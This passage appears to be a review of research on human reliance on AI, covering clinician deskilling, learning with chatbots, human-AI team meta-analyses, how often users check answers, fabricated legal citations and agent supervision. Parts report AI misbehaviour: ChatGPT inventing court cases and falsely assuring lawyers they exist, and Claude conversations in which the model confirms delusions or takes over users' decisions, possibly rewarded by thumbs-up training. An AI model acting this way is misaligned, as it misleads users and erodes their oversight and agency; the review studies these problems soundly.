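Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who were already skilled at colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on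 they used it on some days but not others.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a clear drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

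Other changes around the time the clinics introduced AI could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, that the extra work might have caused the drop. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

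In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks some differences between the patients probably remained after adjustment. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, so it can't show whether they were hurrying.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which was still below the old rate without AI, although that difference could be chance. Deskilling could produce this pattern if the AI only partly made up for lost vigilance, but so could a change in patients or workload that lowered the rate both with and without AI. A comparison with similar clinics that had no AI during the same months would help separate these explanations.

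One doctor told The Hospitalist that his detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. This is a good reason to ignore the figures for individual doctors, but a weaker objection to a drop in the detection rate across 1,443 examinations.

The journal printed several replies. In one letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can attend to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might never develop the habit of searching the whole image if they learn to wait for the AI's marks.

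Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Other evidence may point the opposite way. A commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal" about AI-assisted colonoscopy.

### The Stanford review

These three studies come from a much larger literature, most of it weak. For the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University searched a repository of 1,686 papers and found 52 that could credibly show cause and effect. Many of the others were not designed to, since the repository includes descriptive studies and reviews. But among the 868 papers added for the November update, 201 were experiments or similar comparisons, and only 32 met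 the standard.

*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) gives a good reason for such strict selection. It reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which found benefits. The audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand material than when it produces their work, though neither use helps consistently. They describe an experiment by Barcaui in which 85 Brazilian students prepared a presentation. Those with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for those without, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American students read up on an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. When tested without AI straight afterwards and a week later, students who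 had used it knew more about the topic. Those who had mainly used it to draft the essay wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote one alone.

Using a chatbot doesn't always leave people less able once it is taken away. The economist David Deming, who read more than 75 studies, found only a handful of good ones in January 2026, and those clearly showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November, newer experiments had given him "some cause for optimism", as he writes in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026).

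Most of the newer studies in the review took place in universities, and none shows whether learning gains last in the long term. A language model did the first round of screening and may have discarded some good papers.

### Study modes and hint-giving tutors

Chatbot makers now offer study modes, in which the chatbot guides students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Study Mode asks Socratic questions and gives feedback. Google's Gemini Guided Learning breaks a problem into prompted steps. Anthropic's Claude Code has learning and explanatory modes for programmers.

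The Stanford review includes tests of Study Mode and Guided Learning. In a study by Kao and colleagues, 90 Taiwanese pupils aged about 16 worked on an inquiry task with Study Mode, with feedback from classmates or with neither. The Study Mode group scored highest on argumentation and critical thinking. In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI tested Guided Learning with 1,423 pupils over eight weeks. Teachers used it in half their mathematics lessons, with pupils working in pairs, and scores were 0.258 standard deviations higher than with ordinary teaching. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more.

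Both results are encouraging, but neither study compared a chatbot's study mode with its ordinary mode. The gain in Sierra Leone might have come as much from the pair work, the teachers' objectives and the class discussions as from the chatbot withholding answers.

Experiments that isolate the effect of hints are less favourable. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American students feedback from GPT-5. Students who immediately received the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. Oreopoulos and colleagues added a tutor that gave hints and explanations to a mathematics program used by 6,997 pupils in American middle schools. Pupils with the tutor practised more slowly, completed fewer questions and learned no more overall than pupils without it.

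Walker and colleagues point out that the successful Turkish tutor used guidance written by teachers and never gave the answer, while the tool in Cao's experiment generated its own hints and eventually revealed the answer. The quality of the hints may matter more than delaying the answer, because a bad hint wastes a student's time and a worked example can teach a beginner a lot.

Making people try a task before they see the AI's suggestions doesn't guarantee that they learn. Singh and colleagues had 97 graduate students write hints about faulty code. Students who saw the AI's suggestions only after submitting their own hints wrote better ones than students without AI, but did no better on a later test. Cognitive forcing could likewise improve the decision at hand without making the person more skilled.

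### When losing a skill is a fair exchange

Few people regret losing the ability to do long division quickly. Van de Sande and colleagues compare clinical AI to calculators and autopilot, and argue that losing practice at a task becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve what people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Bastani and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot for the same reason.

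Where the only danger is that the AI will sometimes be absent, the exchange is a matter of arithmetic. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Suppose that AI really adds those eight points, and that using it lowers doctors' unaided rate by the six points seen in Poland. If a clinic has AI on for a share *s* of its examinations, it gains on average when

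8s > 6(1 − s),

or whenever AI is on for more than about 43% of them. However, Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the unaided arms of such trials had already lost some skill by using AI on other days. If they had lost the full six points, AI would add only two points to what doctors could do before they ever used it, and the clinic would need to have it on more than 75% of the time. (Finding more adenomas is also only a stand-in for preventing cancer.)

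This arithmetic leaves out the skill people need while using the AI. A doctor still has to notice a growth the AI missed and reject a mark on healthy tissue. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less over the image and mistook normal tissue for a growth more often. In programming, forgetting the exact syntax of a command matters little, because a programmer can look it up. Forgetting how to debug is more serious for someone whose job is to approve an AI's code, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging.

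Experienced people and beginners also face different risks. A doctor who has performed 2,000 colonoscopies may recover her old habits after some practice, though the Polish study did not test this. A trainee who has always had AI never formed those habits and may not realise they are missing.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. The records would show a decline that average results with AI could hide. If the AI does help, patients examined without it are more likely to leave with an undetected growth. Hospitals could avoid much of that risk by using simulations, which van de Sande and colleagues also suggest.

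## Reviews that pool the experiments on people working with AI

A single experiment tests one task, one AI system and one group of people, so its result may not hold elsewhere. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect and see where the effect is larger or smaller. Researchers often put different outcomes on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

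A pooled average can be misleading. If AI advice raises scores by half a standard deviation in one hospital and lowers them by the same amount in another, the pooled effect is zero, which is wrong for both hospitals. Pooling also puts speed, accuracy and quality on the same scale, although finishing a report sooner and getting a diagnosis right aren't equally important.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

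*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The experiments therefore did not show complementarity on average, which would require the combination to outperform both. The second comparison is demanding, because an employer can choose the better of the two only if it knows in advance which that is.

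Human-AI pairs outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the more accurate of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). An average of −0.23 is roughly what we would expect if the AI was better in two-thirds of the comparisons. If AI overtakes people on more tasks, the average will probably fall further, even if people use its advice just as well as before.

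Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI did better by itself. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which beat either one working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the results differed because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

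There is also a simpler explanation. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and someone who mostly keeps their own answers will score close to what they would score alone. If they are better than the AI, their own score is the one to beat, and a little good advice takes them past it. If the AI is better, they start below its score and have to defer to it most of the time just to match it.

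The type of task also made a statistically significant difference. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When people created open-ended work, such as a text or an image, the pairs did slightly better (g = 0.19), but this estimate comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally than decision-making, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person picked one. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. The average result of those three was positive, but far too uncertain to show that dividing the task in advance works better.

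Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference on average, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention. That goes further than the evidence, because some designs may work even if the average effect across many designs isn't significant. In the maze experiments, for example, the same kind of explanation helped in large mazes but not in small ones. The finding is still a good reason not to expect much from simply adding a confidence percentage to a screen.

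### An automated update in 2026

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers.

| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative |
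| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both reviews show the same pattern, although they have almost no studies in common. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 could easily be due to chance. The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, the ones that tested the AI alone. The other 397 can show that AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done better without them. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank the second figure to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

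Pairs did better in both comparisons when the person and the AI divided the work. This supports the suggestion from 2024, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with divided work may differ from the other experiments in other ways. They also ran many such comparisons without correcting for how many they ran.

Explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone. The paper reports no such link when the comparison is with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. This may be because explanations make people agree with the AI more often, which raises their scores if the AI is usually right.

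The agents may have made errors. An auditing agent built on a different company's model checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first decisions about which papers to keep and 83% of the later ones, and it found no wrong figures among the extracted results. The human checks were just as small, and the researchers did them themselves. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

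Both reviews include only peer-reviewed papers, so the AI in them is usually older than what people now use. Neither shows whether people kept their skills afterwards.

### Different names for the same behaviour

Studies of reliance often measure it in different ways, which makes their results harder to pool. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of scoring reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments used what the reviewers call the traditional view, which is based only on the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which also includes the person's first answer. Two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

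| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |

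Taking good advice therefore counts as appropriate reliance in one study and as a kind of overreliance in another. The choice of definition can also change the results a great deal. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 yes-or-no questions. The user has already made the same mistake on 60 of them and sticks to it. On the other 40, the user is right at first but switches to the AI's answer ten times. Under the traditional view, all 70 wrong final answers count as overreliance, a rate of 70%. Schemmer and colleagues' approach includes only the 40 questions the user first got right, which gives a rate of 25%.

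Raees and Papangelis also list what seemed to affect appropriate reliance:

| Effect | What the studies examined |
|---|---|
| Helped | Cognitive forcing, second opinions, cognitive effort, "deductive" explanations |
| Harmed | Task difficulty, a poor impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| No effect | Explanations using examples or highlighted features, showing the AI's uncertainty |

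This list does not pool the findings into a single estimate. Most entries rest on one or two studies, and the entry on showing uncertainty rests on only one. Designers may be unable to change some of the factors listed, such as task difficulty. Whether something "helped" also depends on the measure. In the meal experiment, making people think first reduced overreliance but left their accuracy over all the meals about the same.

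The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to what to test next, but a hospital shouldn't choose a design from it.

### When the AI is better alone

The pooled results support an objection to the human-centred commitment. If the AI is more accurate than the person, letting the person overrule it will often make the decision worse, and the mistake may harm someone else.

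In October 2026, Microsoft announced results for MAI-DxO, a medical diagnostic system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

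This leaves a physician who reviews the AI's answers little room to improve on them, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that the AI is right on 83% of cases, that the physician alone would be right on 36%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The physician would then be right where the AI is wrong in about 6% of cases (0.17 × 0.36), and the AI would be right where the physician is wrong in about 53% (0.83 × 0.64). A physician who always knew when to overrule the AI would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. One who corrected the AI in half of those 6% but wrongly overruled it in a tenth of the 53% would lower accuracy to about 81%. If the cases the AI gets wrong are also harder for physicians, as seems likely, the possible gain is even smaller.

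The comparison has limits. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the benchmark, reports testing 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to specialists. The paper also raises the question of whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. The newer results also leave out specialist teams, and they do not show whether patients would recover sooner.

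Naming the disease is also only part of a doctor's work. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were very accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* consider current benchmarks inadequate for judging medical superintelligence and want tests closer to real clinical work.

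These are good reasons not to put MAI-DxO in charge of a hospital now, but they don't answer the objection, because a later system might pass better tests against whole teams. Anyone who defends human involvement should be able to explain what purpose it would still serve if that happened.

### Reasons to keep people involved

One reply is that people catch errors the AI can't detect. A doctor may notice that a patient winces on standing up, or that his daughter answers every question for him. The benchmark could not test this because physicians in the 2025 version never saw a patient. They typed their questions into the same text chat as the AI, and another AI model answered from the case file.

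This reply is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. Doctors must have useful extra information and overrule the AI mostly when they are right, as Campagner and colleagues' conditions require. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study could show how often a physician is right when the AI is wrong, but a further experiment would be needed to test whether physicians can recognise those cases.

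Even if people can't spot an AI system's errors in individual cases, they may still be able to find them by reviewing outcomes across many cases. A team that followed up 500 cases, without overruling any diagnoses, could notice that the system keeps missing the same disease in younger women.

Accountability is a different kind of reason for keeping a person involved. All three ways of scoring reliance, as Raees and Papangelis describe them, assume that a person stays in control and is responsible for the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise accepted in 2024 that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out full automation, and that improving on people alone is then a worthwhile goal. The view that someone should have to answer for a harmful decision is a moral one, but whether having a person approve each case achieves this is an empirical question, and Ben Green's work gives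 reason for doubt. A hospital could instead accept liability for the system, explain its decisions and run an appeals process, without having a doctor approve each diagnosis.

Some choices also involve values that accuracy doesn't measure. Two patients with the same cancer can reasonably choose different treatments if one wants as much time as possible and the other wants to avoid months of side effects. No benchmark can score either choice as correct, because how much a longer life is worth compared with a more comfortable one is a moral and personal question. But whether a doctor or an AI is better at finding out what the patient wants is an empirical question, and a hurried doctor might well do worse. The argument from values is therefore strong for involving the patient but weaker for involving the doctor.

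People also have a claim to decide about their own lives, whether or not they are good at it. A competent adult may refuse an operation that every doctor and every AI system recommends. This reply is purely moral, so raising the AI's score from 83% to 99% would not weaken it. On this view, patients must be able to understand what the AI recommends and refuse it, but they may also choose to leave the decision to the system.

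The claim doesn't extend to decisions about other people. A parent choosing a dose of fever medicine is deciding for a child, who is owed the right dose no matter who works it out. A clerk who rules on benefit claims has no personal right to overrule a more accurate system. If the system alone would wrongly refuse fewer people, applicants could reasonably prefer it to the clerk, as long as they could still appeal to someone with the power to change the decision.

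## Surveys and conversation records of whether users check answers

A person responsible for a decision can correct an AI's mistake only if they notice it, and they will miss many mistakes unless they check. Participants in an experiment know that someone will look at their answers, but at home or at work usually nobody is looking, and checking takes time. To find out what people do in ordinary use, researchers have surveyed users or analysed records of their conversations with chatbots.

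### What people say about checking

In May 2025, before their experiment with chatbot screenshots, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers sometimes but not always, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

The 94.7% includes people who look up one answer a month and people who look up nine in ten. Other replies suggest that many users check only occasionally. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 3.41 with "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.12 with a statement about not fact-checking answers unless they seem obviously false. People who check only obviously false answers will miss any mistake that sounds plausible. About 81% of respondents had noticed a false answer in the past 30 days, so the share who received one may be higher.

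People most often checked answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources and reading what other internet users had written. They least often compared several chatbots or asked the AI how confident it was. Yet 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. People seem to want this warning but rarely ask for it, so most will probably see an uncertainty display only if it appears automatically.

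They may also misread it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who all thought a confidence indicator would be useful, and several would have used it to decide how much to check. But they disagreed about what a percentage meant. If an answer contains 20 statements and carries the label "85% confident", their readings would include these:

- There is an 85% chance that the answer is right.
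- 17 of the 20 statements are right.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.

One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. The interviewees didn't see a fuller label, such as "right 85 times out of 100 on questions like this", which might leave less room for misreading. Eight interviews with young people can't establish how common these misreadings are.

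In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, and collected 936 examples of their AI use. All of them used AI at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers with more confidence in themselves reported more. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes the overall change as a shift in effort from producing material towards verifying information, fitting the AI's replies into their work and overseeing the task.

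Thinking less critically can be reasonable, since some checks aren't worth the time. Microsoft Research, where several of the researchers worked, reports that people may review output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes, and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. But the workers may have been overconfident in the AI. A survey of confidence and effort can't show whether they were without measuring how often the AI was right.

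Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Students who trusted AI more also used it more routinely. Those whose routine use was one standard deviation above average scored lower on three self-reported habits:

| Habit in coursework | Difference, in standard deviations |
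|---|---|
| Reflection, such as noticing gaps in one's understanding | −0.66 |
| Critical thinking | −0.41 |
| Wanting to understand why something works | −0.21 |

Students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk or confident with computers were more prone to this pattern, and those with earlier AI experience were no less prone to it. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cycle in which routine use weakens students' thinking habits and makes them rely on AI more. But they surveyed each student only once, and students who already dislike puzzling things out may use AI more. The questions were also about coursework in general, so a student could report little reflection and still check what a chatbot wrote.

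Gao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *To Use or Not to Use*, found that 79% of 156 students questioned the validity and reliability of AI answers. But students who doubt AI answers don't necessarily check them, and may even hand one in unread.

### What users write back

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, to see what users did after receiving an answer. The pairs come from two collections of English conversations. One contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly. The other contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share for research. The most recent conversations are from October 2025.

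An AI model read each answer, the user's next message and some of the earlier conversation, then gave the message one of four labels. If a chatbot had told a parent to give 8 ml of fever medicine, the labels would work like this:

- Checking: the parent asks for evidence or confirmation without offering another answer ("Are you sure?").
- Challenging: the parent disputes the answer or corrects it ("The label says 4 ml").
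- Accepting: the parent carries on without visibly questioning the answer ("When can I give the next dose?").
- Not qualifying: the answer contained nothing to check, or the reply was unrelated or too unclear to interpret.

A message that both checked and challenged the answer counted as a challenge. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 qualifying pairs.

A human reviewer agreed with the model's label on 89% of 200 messages labelled as checking and 92% of 200 labelled as challenging. Nobody measured how many questioning messages the model had missed, so the true share could be higher or lower than 28.7%. The share also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more often about technical problems or finding information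 than about writing.

The records don't include clicks on sources or anything users did outside the chat. If the parent reads the bottle, sees that 8 ml is right and asks about the next dose, Biswas and Lin's method would count this as accepting the answer. If the bottle shows that 8 ml is wrong and the parent writes back to complain, it would count as challenging the answer. If the parent closes the app instead, the data would not include the answer at all, because Biswas and Lin included only answers that received a reply.

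Users who visibly question an answer may also fail to check it successfully. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is still relying on the system that gave the answer, and a user's challenge to an answer may be wrong.

Many answers gave users little to check them against. Biswas and Lin used software to search for phrases that invoked research, experts, reports or another authority, and found them in 31.9% of the checkable answers. Only 1.33% included a web address. In a small review, about two-thirds of the software's matches were correct. Adjusting for this lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address.

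However, the 1.33% may understate what users saw, because the saved conversations may have lost links that were on the screen. Perplexity is a search tool that displays its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the records contained a web address. Where the original answer had no link, a phrase like "according to official guidance" made it sound better supported without showing the user where to look.

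Users checked hedged answers only slightly more than unhedged ones. Biswas and Lin compared answers that expressed uncertainty with those that didn't, adjusting for topic, answer length, model and stage of the conversation. After a hedged answer, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. For example, if users checked 10 unhedged answers for every 70 they accepted, they would check 11 similar hedged answers for every 70 they accepted.

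Answers that suggested verifying the information or seeking confirmation were more strongly linked with checking (1.23). These associations may not be causal, because a chatbot may hedge more on hard questions, where users would have questioned the answers anyway. The data also don't show whether hedged answers were wrong more often, so even a large increase in checking would not show that users had checked the wrong answers.

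Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) applied a similar method to 9,830 multi-exchange Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced output such as a document, an app or code, users gave more detailed instructions. They were also less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points). The polished output may have looked finished to them, or, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may have checked it outside the recorded conversations, for example by running the code or showing the document to a colleague.

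### Why the two figures can't be compared

Some people probably exaggerate how much they check answers, but comparing the 94.7% of people who say they sometimes check with the 28.7% of answers that users visibly questioned can't show this, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of answers.

| | Warren and colleagues' survey | Biswas and Lin's records |
|---|---|---|
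| What the percentage counts | People | Answers that received a reply |
| Typical check | Looking something up outside the chat | Questioning the chatbot in the next message |
| Who is included | US adults who use AI at least monthly | People who shared their conversations |
| Main source of error | Faulty memory and the wish to seem careful | Wrong labels and checks outside the chat |

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each person receives 20 answers from a chatbot in a month. Ninety-five of them look up one answer online without telling the chatbot, and the other five never check. A survey would correctly find that 95% of people check at least sometimes, although they would have checked only 95 of 2,000 answers, or just under 5%. The conversation records would show no checking at all. Records can also overstate checking, because someone who wrote "Are you sure?" after every answer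 would appear to check them all without ever consulting another source.

Neither study measured how many wrong answers people catch, which is the figure that matters most for oversight. Researchers could get closer by recording volunteers' chats and browsing, with permission, establishing which answers were wrong, and later asking the same volunteers how often they had checked. Kim and colleagues recorded clicks on links, but only in a short online task with questions the researchers had chosen.

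### Conversations in which users hand over judgement

Users cannot look up the answers to some questions, such as whether to leave a partner or how to reply to an angry parent. In these cases, human agency depends less on checking facts than on whether people still decide for themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that people were not deciding for themselves. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic.

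One Claude model first removed conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated each remaining conversation none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. The first covers distorted beliefs, such as when the AI confirms a user's delusion. The second covers value judgements, when users let the AI decide what is right or wrong. The third covers actions, when the AI makes personal decisions for users or writes their messages to people close to them. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from AI-written summaries of groups of conversations.

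The ratings measure how likely a conversation is to lead a user astray, and do not establish that it did. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handed-over value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handed-over actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate on one of the scales, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

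The rates for severe cases are less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale this is a lenient test, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on all but the severe ones.

Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions like "what should I do?", and seldom objected to the answers. They may have chosen this freely, since it can be sensible to defer to someone who knows more. But some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Anthropic's constitution treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, and these users did not.

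Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on decisions they had left to the chatbot in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

The researchers also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations classed as moderate or severe on any of the three scales received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on a value judgement or decision they had left to the AI. This drop partly reflects the method, since the researchers identified many of those cases by users' expressions of regret. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

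Training a model to earn more thumbs up could therefore encourage it to take over people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the reward models that Anthropic trains on preferences, using prompts written to invite this behaviour. The reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged it much.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have strong reasons to check citations, because a false one can harm a client and bring a penalty, and a quick search usually shows whether a case exists. Court records of invented citations therefore provide unusually clear examples of checking that failed.

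In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing the airline over an alleged knee injury filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had searched for some of the cases and failed to find them, but assumed that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own", according to the law firm Proskauer. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers supplied most of them after ChatGPT told them that the cases "indeed exist" (described in an encyclopedia entry on *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*). The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He wrote that using AI was not improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate (quoted in LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023)).

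The lawyers did check, but they trusted the chatbot's assurance that the cases were real over a search that had found nothing. In Biswas and Lin's records, asking ChatGPT whether they were real would have counted as checking.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had expected the publicity to deter other lawyers, but the problem continued. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI, which contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

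The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October. The next month, The Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a case that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

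We can't tell from these totals how often people fail to check. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers deleted before filing. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

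The number of cases has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before, with fewer invented cases to catch.

Better models may also leave mistakes that are harder to find. Hicks describes AI-written briefs that cite real cases for points they don't support, or rely on decisions that another court has since set aside. Free software can now show in seconds whether a cited case exists, but someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

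## Records of people supervising AI agents

People supervising AI agents have to judge actions as well as answers, because agents run commands, edit files, send messages and make purchases, often in long sequences. Some of these actions can't be undone. A lawyer who gets an invented citation from a chatbot can still check it before filing the brief, but an agent could file the brief itself.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

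Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The manager could supervise it in four main ways:

- Approve each step: the agent asks before every deletion.
- Review a plan: the agent lists the folders it intends to delete, and the manager corrects the list before work starts.
- Watch and interrupt: the agent deletes files without asking, while the manager follows along and can stop it.
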